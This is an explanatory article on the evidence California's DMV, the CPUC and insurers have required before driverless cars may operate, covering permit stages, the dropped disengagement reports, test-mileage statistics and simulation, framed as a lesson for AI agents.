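# The safety evidence regulators and insurers accepted for driverless cars, and what it suggests for AI agents

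## Who decides whether a driverless car may operate, and what must they be shown?

A driverless car is a road vehicle in which a computer system does all the driving, with nobody in the driver's seat. The best-known examples in the United States are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in a growing number of cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest service, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox compete with it. Other companies are building driverless freight trucks.

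A driverless car needs permission to operate on public roads, and someone must be able to pay when it crashes. Regulators and insurers make those decisions. Since the mid-2010s, companies have given them evidence including test mileage, simulation results, crash statistics, claims records and long written arguments about safety. Developers of AI agents (systems that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running code or making payments, with little step-by-step supervision) now face a similar question about what they should have to show before release.

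### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The scale turns on who performs the driving task, which the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* breaks down into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination is not part of it. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

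Driver assistance, at levels 1 and 2, may steer and brake, but a human must keep watching the road and remains the driver. An automated driving system (ADS), at levels 3 to 5, does all the driving within set conditions without a human watching. At level 3, a person must stay ready to take over. Robotaxis are level 4, where the system handles its own failures, bringing the car to a stable stop if necessary. A level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a human could.

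California's permit rules apply only to cars at level 3 or above, so companies have a reason to describe their cars as less automated. To prevent this, the DMV counts a car as autonomous if its maker designed it with the goal of reaching level 3 or above, even if an employee sits in the seat to monitor it during testing. In doubtful cases, the DMV may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage to decide.

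That employee is the safety driver, a trained person who sits in the driver's seat during testing and can take over immediately. Much of the early evidence about automated driving comes from cars with a safety driver aboard, so it describes a human and a machine working together.

Every ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which it is designed to work. A company applying to deploy in California must name the ODD and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it. Approval covers only that domain, so the regulator judges whether the system is safe in those conditions rather than in general. The company must apply again to add a new area or road type, extend the hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

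### Three gates

A driverless car company must meet separate requirements for the vehicle, its operation on the road and the company's ability to pay for harm.

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle itself through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for equipment. Manufacturers self-certify, declaring their own compliance, and the government checks afterwards. The European Union and many other jurisdictions instead use type approval, which requires an authority to approve a design before it can be sold. Under self-certification, manufacturers need little proof in advance unless a design departs from the standards, as a car without a steering wheel may, in which case they need an exemption. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that Zoox had obtained an exemption and that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for deploying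 its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process.

Existing federal standards do not test how well a computer drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, but the law firm Covington notes that the agency neither approves nor comments on them.

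Permission to operate comes from the states, which have always licensed human drivers. California's legislature passed a law in 2012 ordering the DMV to write rules for autonomous vehicles. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) dates the first testing rules, which required a driver in the car, to 2014. Some other states require far less in advance. The line between state and federal authority is disputed. When the DMV revised its rules in 2026, it narrowed several equipment requirements after companies objected that vehicle design is NHTSA's responsibility. Covington thinks some of the remaining requirements could still conflict with federal law.

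The third gate is financial responsibility. In California, a company must prove that it can pay court judgments for injury, death or damage ($5 million for a testing permit). It may do so with an insurance policy, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. Only the insurance policy necessarily involves an underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk and on what terms. The issuer of a bond pays if the company fails to, so it presumably cares mainly about whether the company is solvent. A self-insured company shows that it can pay out of its own funds. A company can therefore meet this requirement without any insurer having studied how its cars drive.

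### One company's path through California

Under current rules, a company that wants to sell driverless rides in San Francisco in ordinary-sized cars starts by testing them on a track or similar site. There it must reproduce the intended operating conditions (the operational design domain, or ODD) as closely as practicable and satisfy itself that road testing is safe.

The company then applies to the DMV for a permit to test with a safety driver. The application describes the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk in the stated use. The company must train its safety drivers and vouch for their records. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies a candidate. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

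After 50,000 autonomous miles throughout its operational design domain (ODD), a company may apply to test with the driver's seat empty. At this stage, the DMV expects an assessment of the data from earlier testing, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and details of the remote staff who help a car when its software cannot determine what to do. The company still may not charge fares. It must also keep its permit to test with a driver valid, and losing that permit ends its right to driverless testing.

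The next permit, for deployment, allows commercial use. To get it, the company must complete another 50,000 miles, this time driverless, and file its collision reports, records of hard braking and of cars stranded in traffic, and a long series of certifications signed under penalty of perjury. In one of these, the company certifies that it is satisfied, based on its own test results, that the vehicles are safe to deploy. The DMV must give the public 30 days' notice before approving a car that needs no driver. The permit does not expire, but the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke it.

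To sell rides, the company also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers and treats a robotaxi firm as a kind of charter operator. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal issued in September, describes the procedure. The company submits a map of its DMV-approved ODD and a passenger safety plan. It also files a "30-day attestation", which the CPUC introduced so that a fleet would gain experience on California roads before carrying passengers. For driverless commercial service, CPUC staff review the request and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. Waymo completed this step in August 2023. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, its CPUC authority lapses automatically.

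The California DMV adopted the current version of the sequence on 28 April 2026, as part of a general revision of its rules. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published by the DMV, sets out the main changes. Companies may now seek permits for heavy trucks, which need 500,000 test miles at each phase. Applicants must prepare a safety case, and reports of system failures, stranded cars and hard braking replace older measures. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can cut a fleet's size, area or hours without suspending it. The rules may still change, because the California Teamsters, a union representing drivers, have promised to challenge them in court, according to Covington.

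### The legal test

Under the California DMV's rule, the department must grant a deployment permit if the application is complete and the company has tested the system enough to satisfy the department that it poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The earlier wording, struck out in the department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, was that the vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads".

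The change made the wording somewhat more consistent. The RSI Coalition (2017) had complained that the draft rules used "safe" in some places and "unreasonable risk" in others, and warned that courts might borrow these phrases when deciding who was liable for a crash. The DMV now uses "unreasonable risk" in its criteria for granting, refusing and suspending permits. It took the word "unreasonable" from the standard NHTSA applies when investigating defects, at least in the passages on roadside inspection, where it explained its choice.

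The DMV's list of 52 defined terms does not include "unreasonable risk". It does include "imminent hazard", the ground for stopping a company at once, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The rules set no maximum number of crashes for a given exposure, meaning the amount of activity over which one counts harm, such as miles driven. They also set no human benchmark, meaning the crash rate of human drivers with which an ADS might be compared.

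Leaving the phrase undefined is defensible. Nobody in 2026 could name a crash rate that would suit both a shuttle on a campus and a truck on a motorway, and a fixed number would encourage companies to aim for that number. But without a definition, applicants cannot know beforehand how much evidence is enough, and outsiders cannot check afterwards whether the DMV applied the same standard to two companies. Requiring a safety case does not solve this, because the DMV defines a safety case as an argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Each company has to propose its own account of what is reasonable, and the DMV decides whether to accept it. In practice, the evidence the DMV has found sufficient defines the test.

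### Four meanings of "accepted"

Companies often say that a regulator or an insurer has accepted their safety evidence. That can mean four different things.

| Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A company had to file it | The DMV demands 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing |
| Relied on | The decision-maker cited it in the reasons | The California Public Utilities Commission proposal cites carriers' on-road experience as grounds for not asking for a new attestation at each change of ODD |
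| Priced | It changed an insurance premium or the terms of cover | An underwriter cuts a fleet's premium after studying its claims record (a hypothetical case) |
| Upheld | It survived a challenge | Waymo's 2023 CPUC approval withstood a legal challenge |

Regulators can accept a kind of evidence and later decide that it is not useful. For about a decade, California required reports of disengagements, which are occasions when a test car left automated mode because the technology failed or safety required a human to take over. The California DMV dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Similarly, a court that upholds a permit has not necessarily endorsed the evidence behind it, since the court may have decided only that the agency acted within its powers.

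### What outsiders can see

The amount of public information varies across the four senses. Anyone can read what the rules require. The DMV also posts the approved locations, hours, weather conditions and speeds for driverless permits, but for testing with a safety driver it publishes only a list of companies. Even this disclosure is contested. Tesla told the CPUC that an ODD contains trade secrets and opposed having to disclose it, while Los Angeles, Santa Monica and San Francisco's transport agencies asked for more openness. The CPUC proposal would publish an outline of the ODD in more of its programmes but keep the technical details private.

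Most of the contents of permit files are not public. The California DMV protects trade secrets in applications, and any outside experts it consults on a safety case are under contract to keep them confidential. The DMV may not have the full evidence either. After companies objected, it required only a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, explaining that the complete material "may be highly technical and voluminous". The DMV must give written notice when it refuses a deployment permit, but its rule on approvals doesn't require it to state reasons. Outsiders must therefore often infer what it relied on when it approved a permit, whereas the CPUC publishes its reasons in its resolutions.

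Pricing is the hardest of the four to observe because an insurance policy is a private contract. The proof of insurance that a company gives the DMV shows that money is available to pay claims, but not what the underwriter read, how it judged the company's safety record, or whether that judgment changed the premium.

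## Why did California collect disengagement reports for a decade and then drop them?

California began requiring disengagement reports in 2014, when every test car had to carry a safety driver. The DMV abolished them in the rules it adopted in April 2026, after companies argued that the figures had little to do with safety. The companies were largely right about the rate that people calculated from the reports, but their argument was a weaker reason to stop collecting reports of the incidents behind it. The replacement leaves out some of the takeovers that matter most.

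### What companies had to file

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required a report only when a failure was detected or when safety required the safety driver to take manual control immediately. Drivers often switched off autonomous mode for ordinary reasons that did not have to be reported, such as parking at the end of a shift.

Each company filed a report by 1 January covering the twelve months to 30 November. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, who or what had switched off autonomous mode, and the cause, in language a non-technical person could follow. It also listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

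Journalists and investors ranked companies by dividing the miles each one drove by its number of disengagements. A company with 100,000 miles and 20 disengagements, for example, scored 5,000 miles per disengagement. The rule did not require this calculation, and the filings had too little information for a fair comparison. Companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove. A reader might learn that 15 of the 20 disengagements happened on city streets, but not whether city streets made up a tenth of the driving or nearly all of it.

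### Why the ranking misled

The definition of a disengagement depended on judgement. If a cyclist wobbled and the safety driver grabbed the wheel, the company had to decide whether safety had required it. One company could replay the moment in simulation, find that the car would have stopped in time, and decide it had nothing to report, while another might count every such case. The California DMV tried to stop this filtering in its April 2025 draft, which demanded reports "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likelihood of crashes".

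The disengagement rate also depended on the roads a company tested on and the instructions it gave its drivers. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. Company A drives in quiet suburbs, where its software makes 10 dangerous mistakes. Company B drives in a city centre, where its software makes 40. A's software would have made 80 on the same city streets, so B has the safer system.

Company A tells its safety drivers to wait and see whether the car corrects itself. They take over in 5 of the 10 cases. The car recovers in 4 of the other 5 and hits something in the fifth. Company B tells its drivers to step in at the first sign of trouble. They take over in all 40 cases and in 10 more that turn out to have been harmless, so B reports 50 disengagements.

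| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles on the same city streets | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous mistakes on the roads it actually drove | 10 | 40 |
| Reported disengagements | 5 | 50 |
| Miles per disengagement | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Collisions | 1 | 0 |

B looks ten times worse than A. Moving A to the city would not correct the ranking. If its drivers still stepped in only half the time, A would report 40 disengagements, or one every 2,500 miles, which is still better than B. Leaving out B's 10 harmless takeovers as well would produce a tie. B would rank higher only if A's drivers also took over every time, which would put A at 1,250 miles per disengagement and B at 2,500. The filings gave outsiders too little information to make these corrections.

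A company could also improve its score without changing its software, by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. During testing, the safety driver is the main protection against a mistake turning into a crash, so the ranking gave companies a reason to weaken that protection, whether or not any of them did.

Disengagements became a less useful measure as the technology advanced. A car with an empty driver's seat has nobody to take over, and the California DMV pointed out that an automated driving system can remain engaged while the car is stuck in the road. The reporting duty also applied only to testing, so the figures left out miles driven with paying passengers under a deployment permit.

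It is hard to test whether fleets with more disengagements go on to have more crashes. While a safety driver is aboard, each takeover may prevent a collision, so a fleet can have a high disengagement rate and a low crash rate. A fair test would compare each fleet's disengagements during testing with its crashes after the driver has left, on the same roads and for many companies, but few companies have driven enough miles both with and without a safety driver. When the California DMV explained why it was removing the reports, it cited the companies' comments but no study of this kind. When it proposed a threshold for reporting hard braking, however, it cited several academic studies and an insurer's finding that people who brake hard more often have a greater risk of an accident.

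### Did the reports decide any permit?

California regulators accepted disengagement reports in the sense that they required companies to file them, but it is less clear that anyone relied on them. In April 2025, the California DMV wrote that it would continue to use the reports in conversations with manufacturers about development and repairs. It also planned to use them to summarise a company's testing when the company applied to test without a driver. Under the draft rules, the applicant would have had to explain the cause of every disengagement in the previous year and what it had done about each one.

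The DMV did not name any permit that it had granted, refused or suspended because of disengagement reports, either when it proposed to expand the reports or when it explained why it was dropping them. The reports may still have influenced some decisions, since officials may well have had the figures when they decided on some permits, and the department does not have to publish its reasons for approving one.

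The California DMV also rejected a "strike system" suggested by members of the public, in which a close call would count against a company if the car had proved unable to avoid it. Rather than tie its decisions to a count of incidents, the DMV preferred to judge the whole system from the safety case and from reports of collisions and other events. Its best-known recent restriction, which barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, came after particular incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

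### From expansion to abolition

In April 2025, the California DMV drafted rules that would have collected more disengagement data. The draft replaced the annual report with a monthly one, set standard categories and widened the definition of a disengagement. Companies would have had to report any deactivation that the safety driver judged "appropriate", any that kept the car from leaving its operational design domain (ODD), and any case in which the car brought itself to a safe stop. The draft exempted only disengagements that a company expected, either as part of a planned test or at the geographic edge of the ODD.

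Companies objected to the expansion, and several objected to the measure itself. The truck developer Kodiak told the California DMV that disengagements were not reliable indicators of safety. Aurora, which also builds driverless trucks, found the definition too broad and feared that the public would misread the figures. It wanted them published with context and a human-driver baseline. Volkswagen proposed hard braking, system failures and traffic violations as more meaningful measures, and Daimler Truck preferred safety cases, federal crash reports and police notices.

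Waymo asked the DMV to retire the reports on testing with safety drivers only for "mature" programmes, which was less than the industry eventually got. Under its proposal, experienced companies would instead report how often their cars crashed compared with human drivers, counting airbag deployments, injuries and crashes reported to the police.

In December 2025, the DMV decided to drop both the planned expansion of disengagement reports and the reports themselves. The industry was "collectively opposed" to the expansion, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, and the department supported the recommendation to remove the reporting requirement. Companies had also argued that reports of disengagements, system failures and stranded cars would all count the same event, a car that stops driving and brings itself to a safe state. The DMV kept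 the removal through another round of revisions, and it became final in April 2026. The Teamsters have since sued over the new rules, but their complaint concerns permits for driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

### How the DMV described the old rule

The California DMV gave two different reasons for removing the reports in its Final Statement of Reasons. It wrote in one passage that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance, which allows that they had some value, and in another that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also told a member of the public that removing the reports was one of several steps to reduce the burden on companies.

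Along with its harsher verdict, the DMV said that the old rule, section 227.50, had required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". That does not match the rule's wording in the California Code of Regulations, which limited the duty to detected failures and takeovers that safety required. A precautionary takeover might have met that test, depending on how a company read it, but a routine one would not. The DMV's description fits its own April draft, which included takeovers that the driver judged appropriate, much better than the rule then in force.

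Companies may have reported more than they had to, in which case the annual filings did contain many routine events. Or the DMV may have applied objections about the draft to the old rule when describing it. Either way, the complaint is about which takeovers companies counted, and a clearer definition might have resolved it.

### The system failure report and its gaps

Under the California DMV's new definition, a company testing with a safety driver now reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV calls this a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure".

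The company files these system failure reports monthly. Each one gives the date, time, coordinates and a cause category, such as software, hardware, weather, construction or the actions of other road users. A separate monthly report gives the miles driven. If the DMV publishes both, anyone will be able to calculate miles per system failure, which, like miles per disengagement, will tend to favor companies that drive on easier roads.

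Companies no longer have to report a takeover that happens without a malfunction. Suppose a test car approaches a crossing with all its equipment working, but the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, and the safety driver brakes just in time. The old rule required a report because the driver had to take control immediately for safety. The new rule requires one only if a wrong prediction counts as a malfunction. One company could reasonably classify it as a software problem and report it, while another could argue that the software worked as designed, though the design needs improvement, and not report it. The DMV wanted to remove discretionary events from the data, but companies still have to use discretion in deciding what to report.

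A smaller gap involves failures that the car handles itself. The system failure report covers only cases in which the safety driver takes over, and the report on stranded cars covers only driverless ones, so a car that pulls over on its own with a safety driver aboard may appear in neither.

Reports of hard braking make up for some of this, because the car can log the event without anyone deciding whether it was serious. A company must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. Waymo proposed a threshold of 8 metres per second squared, with other limits, and estimated that its version would cut the number of reports by more than 98 per cent. The California DMV refused to set the threshold that high because it would miss early signs of trouble. But it limited the reports to braking in autonomous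 mode on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets. The near miss at the crossing would not qualify, because the speed limit was too low and a human did the braking. The DMV can still demand details of any incident it learns about.

### The case for keeping the data

In April 2025, seven months before it dropped the reports, the California DMV argued that disengagement data could show what in its surroundings an automated driving system had trouble handling, and that monthly filing would let officials see this almost as it happened. This use of the data doesn't depend on ranking companies. If a company describes a dozen takeovers at the same kind of junction, an official can ask about them, even if the company's total is meaningless.

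The California DMV called Waymo's proposal to compare crash rates with those of human drivers "compelling" but turned it down, because small fleets would not have enough crashes for a statistically sound comparison and the department wanted to see problems sooner than that method would allow. Both are reasons to collect data on events that happen more often than crashes, and takeovers by safety drivers are among the most frequent.

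The department said that reports of system failures and stranded cars would represent safety performance more accurately. This is plausible for equipment faults and for cars with nobody inside to take over. It is less convincing for poor decisions by software that is otherwise working normally, because catching those is one of a safety driver's main jobs.

The companies had a better argument on cost. Waymo told the California DMV that the April draft as a whole would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, and listed the wider, monthly disengagement reports among the causes. A cheaper option was to keep the old annual report and require companies to break down their mileage by road type. That would have made the figures easier to interpret, although companies would still have decided which takeovers were necessary for safety.

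## How many test miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

The number of miles needed depends on the type of harm. A fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do. To show that it has no more reported crashes per mile than they do, it would need about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash. California's 2026 rules introduced minimum test mileages. They require 100,000 miles before an ordinary-sized robotaxi can carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, which is too few miles to show either.

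### The rule of three

A dangerous car can have a clean record by luck. A car that crashes once every 100,000 miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without a crash, and a 5 per cent chance of driving its first 300,000 without one.

If a car has a probability r of crashing in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance is 5 per cent when rn = 2.996, or when r is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the car would complete n miles without a crash less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate after n miles without a crash, and call this the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower than 3/n, but n miles without a crash are not enough evidence to establish that.

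*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015.

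The 95 per cent confidence standard is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent for components. At that level the requirement would fall to about 64 million miles, still far more than a test fleet of that period could drive.

### Deaths during the test, and the size of the improvement

Any death during the test raises the number of miles required. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet must drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim. After two deaths it must drive 578 million, and after ten about 1.6 billion.

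It takes even more driving to show that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths at the 2013 rate and the fleet about 43. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, that gap is just large enough to rule out chance with 95 per cent confidence. But 43 is an average, so about half the time the fleet would have more deaths through bad luck and fail the test. To give it an 80 per cent chance of passing, the test would have to last 11 billion miles. If the fleet were only 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles needed.

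Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock give these figures, all at 95 per cent confidence:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about the same as the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
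| A rate below that of human drivers, if the fleet is truly 20 per cent better (80 per cent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE International paper, objected that estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposed a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that figure doesn't depend on the bell curve, and it makes little difference when the expected number of deaths is 43.

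The choice of formula matters more for fleets that are much safer than human drivers. For a fleet that is 90 per cent safer, the formula behind the 11 billion figure requires only about 70 million miles. Human drivers would have a 47 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, so a record without deaths would not show that the fleet was safer. The rule of three still requires 275 million miles without a death, which a fleet that safe would have about a three-in-four chance of completing.

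The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the System Safety mailing list, accepts the figure of 8.8 billion miles but questions why RAND assumed only 100 cars, which would need 400 years to drive that far. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would take 14 years. But a company with that many cars on the road is no longer just testing, so statistical evidence about deaths comes mostly after a regulator has allowed the cars onto the road in large numbers. Kalra and Paddock drew a similar conclusion, and recommended pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

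### Which human drivers?

All of these figures also depend on the human benchmark. Goodall (2021), of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers. A car that only matches the average is therefore safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one. If a regulator set the benchmark at half the average death rate, the fleet would need to drive 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

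The average also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, so one year's figure might be out of date by the end of a decade of testing against it. The benchmark for crashes is also uncertain because people don't report many of them. Kalra and Paddock give 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in 2013, and an estimate of 3.8 with unreported crashes included.

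### What California requires

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets the mileage for driverless testing, and the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 sets it for deployment. Together they require the following before a company can deploy vehicles that need no driver:

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Miles with the driver's seat empty | Miles that must be in California |
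|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed, such as a campus shuttle | 10,000 | 10,000 | All |
| Light, such as a robotaxi | 50,000 | 50,000 | All |
| Heavy, over 10,000 pounds | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 in each phase |

Truck companies may therefore drive up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase in other states. They must give California the same data on those miles as it requires for local testing, and the operational design domain (ODD) must be the same or comparable. The California DMV calls two domains comparable if they are similar enough in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings for results from one to apply to the other. A company that tests on dry, straight interstates in Texas could probably count those miles towards testing for similar freeways in California, but they would be poor evidence that its trucks could safely cross a mountain pass in winter.

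Robotaxi companies, by contrast, must drive the full minimum in California, though they may also submit evidence from elsewhere. The California DMV justified this by the complexity of places such as San Francisco, where light vehicles use dense city streets. It was more flexible with trucks because their developers were already testing on highways in other states.

By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below 30 per million miles. That is about 16 times the 2013 rate of reported crashes and 8 times the estimate that includes unreported crashes. Counting all 100,000 miles also favours the company, because a safety driver was there to prevent crashes for half of them. The 50,000 driverless miles alone give a bound of 60 per million. A fleet that had reportable crashes five times as often as human drivers would still have a 62 per cent chance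 of driving those 50,000 miles without one.

The evidence for trucks is stronger but still insufficient. If they drove 500,000 driverless miles without a crash, the upper bound on their crash rate would be 6 per million miles. That is still above both human figures, which are averages for all vehicles rather than for trucks. We can learn almost nothing about deaths from the test miles, since human drivers cause about one every 92 million miles.

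California requires a company to drive a minimum number of test miles, but those miles do not have to be free of crashes or meet any other standard for how well the car drives.

### What the minimums are for

The California DMV took its 50,000-mile figure from the test records of companies that had already received driverless permits. It based the 500,000-mile figure for trucks on the distances that fleets had driven in other states, with an allowance for longer routes and higher speeds. It requires fewer miles for low-speed vehicles because their routes are more limited. The DMV did not derive any of these numbers from a crash rate.

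California requires a minimum number of test miles but does not treat the total as proof of safety. The department said that a company that reaches the minimum has enough experience to apply, but that it would judge each application as a whole and not rely on mileage alone.

This is a reasonable use for a minimum, although the method is somewhat circular. If past applicants drove 50,000 miles because they thought officials expected about that much, the new rule just makes the old expectation binding. The record of approved companies shows what the DMV has accepted, but not whether 30,000 miles would have been enough or whether 200,000 would have exposed something the department missed.

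Even so, 50,000 miles of testing can reveal common faults. A problem that occurs at least once every 17,000 miles on average has at least a 95 per cent chance of appearing during the test. That should be enough to find a car that often brakes for shadows or gets stuck at roadworks. The test would also give the safety drivers, remote staff and engineers some practice handling such problems before the car runs without a safety driver.

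The strength of this evidence depends on the conditions in which the company drives. The rule requires testing "throughout the operational design domain" but sets no quota for each type of road, time of day or weather. If heavy rain at night makes up 2 per cent of a robotaxi's 50,000 test miles, the company has tested it for only 1,000 miles in those conditions. Even if it never crashed in them, that would not rule out a rate of one crash every 333 miles.

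The minimums are unlikely to delay a large company for long. The 100-car fleet that RAND imagined would drive 50,000 miles in 20 hours. The minimums are a bigger obstacle for a small developer with a few cars, and for truck companies, which Covington calculates must drive a million miles in total. Kodiak, a truck developer that had objected to disengagement reports, was satisfied with the rules as a whole. It told Transport Topics, in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, that they allowed innovation while ensuring strong state oversight.

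### Why old miles lose their value

The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same mix of conditions. But companies update their software often, and each update creates a slightly different driver. If RAND's 100-car fleet changed its software every month, it would drive about 1.8 million miles on each version. If a version had no crashes over that distance, we could draw some conclusions about its rate of ordinary crashes, but conclusions about its rate of deaths would require about 150 times as many miles.

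After an update, a strict analyst would count only the miles driven on the current version, while a lenient one would count them all, assuming that no update has made the car worse. A sensible count is usually somewhere in between, but choosing it requires evidence beyond the mileage total, such as simulation results, about what the update changed.

Companies also have a reason to count crashes and miles selectively. After a serious crash, a company may fix the fault and argue, perhaps correctly, that the crash no longer reflects how its cars drive. But if the update changed the car enough to exclude the crash, the company cannot simply count all the crash-free miles driven before the update.

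Moving to a new city creates a similar problem even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles in dry suburbs without a crash, which puts its crash rate there below 0.3 per million miles. It then moves to a city with trams and snow and drives 10,000 miles without a crash. Those miles alone show only that its crash rate in the new city is below 300 per million miles. How much the suburban record adds depends on how similar the difficulties are in the two places, which someone has to judge.

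### When California requires new miles

California's rules handle this with a list of changes. Besides the changes to area, road type, hours and top speed mentioned earlier, the list includes changes to the days of operation, level of automation or permit restrictions, and the addition of a new vehicle make or model.

Before applying to make any of these changes under a driverless testing permit, a company must drive another 25,000 miles if its vehicles are light, 10,000 if they are low-speed, or 250,000 if they are heavy. Up to 200,000 of the heavy-vehicle miles may come from other states. A safety driver must be aboard for this testing, and the company may not send driverless cars into the new domain until the California DMV approves the change. Companies that already have a deployment permit must drive the same number of miles to amend its operating conditions, but they may do so with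 or without a safety driver.

For light and heavy vehicles, these figures are half the original minimums. The California DMV reasoned that the new application could build on the full safety case and test results the company had already submitted. The requirement doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a robotaxi company that wants to add Sundays to its testing schedule must drive the same 25,000 miles as one that wants to enter Los Angeles for the first time.

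Software updates are not on the list, however large. Applicants now give the software version on their forms so that the DMV can trace risks to particular releases. The DMV also proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to the case's core safety information, but it dropped the idea after companies said that it was unclear what counted as material and that the reporting would be a burden. The DMV can still request a current description of the safety case at any time.

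The California DMV requires companies that deploy vehicles to certify that they will update their software as necessary to improve safety. Requiring a 25,000-mile test before each update would delay repairs and leave known faults on the road for longer. But a major new release could change how a car drives far more than an extra day of operation would. The DMV could have required new test miles for a rewrite of the driving software and exempted small repairs, but it would then have had to define the difference.

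## What weight did simulation and track tests carry?

Simulated miles and test-track miles don't count towards California's minimum test mileage, but a company may still use simulation to support its safety case. The UN and EU rules give simulation a more formal role, but a company must first show that its simulator's results match those of physical tests.

### Three uses of simulation

Companies can replay a recorded drive in simulation and change what the software does. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo did this for drives in which a safety driver took over. The company gave its driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. It then checked whether the simulated path overlapped with the recorded position of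 any other road user.

Recorded traffic, however, cannot react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes where the real one kept going, the recorded car behind will drive straight through it. Waymo therefore also simulated other road users where necessary, so its results depended partly on its assumptions about how people behave.

In that analysis, Waymo used the software version each car was running at the time. A company can also run a new version through old recordings before releasing it, which Waymo calls a simulated deployment. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses simulated deployments to estimate collision rates, which it compares with human benchmarks.

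Engineers can also create scenarios that no car has recorded. CrashSim, a recent tool, uses data from real crashes to generate new ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) divides each crash into four stages: a road user forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, responds and collides. The paper compares the generated crashes with real ones across five broad categories and sixteen narrower types. For the broad categories, it uses the total variation distance, the share of generated crashes that would have to change category to match the real mix. If half of real crashes but 30 per cent of generated ones happened at junctions, the distance would be at least 20 per cent. CrashSim's collisions resembled real ones more closely than those generated by competing methods.

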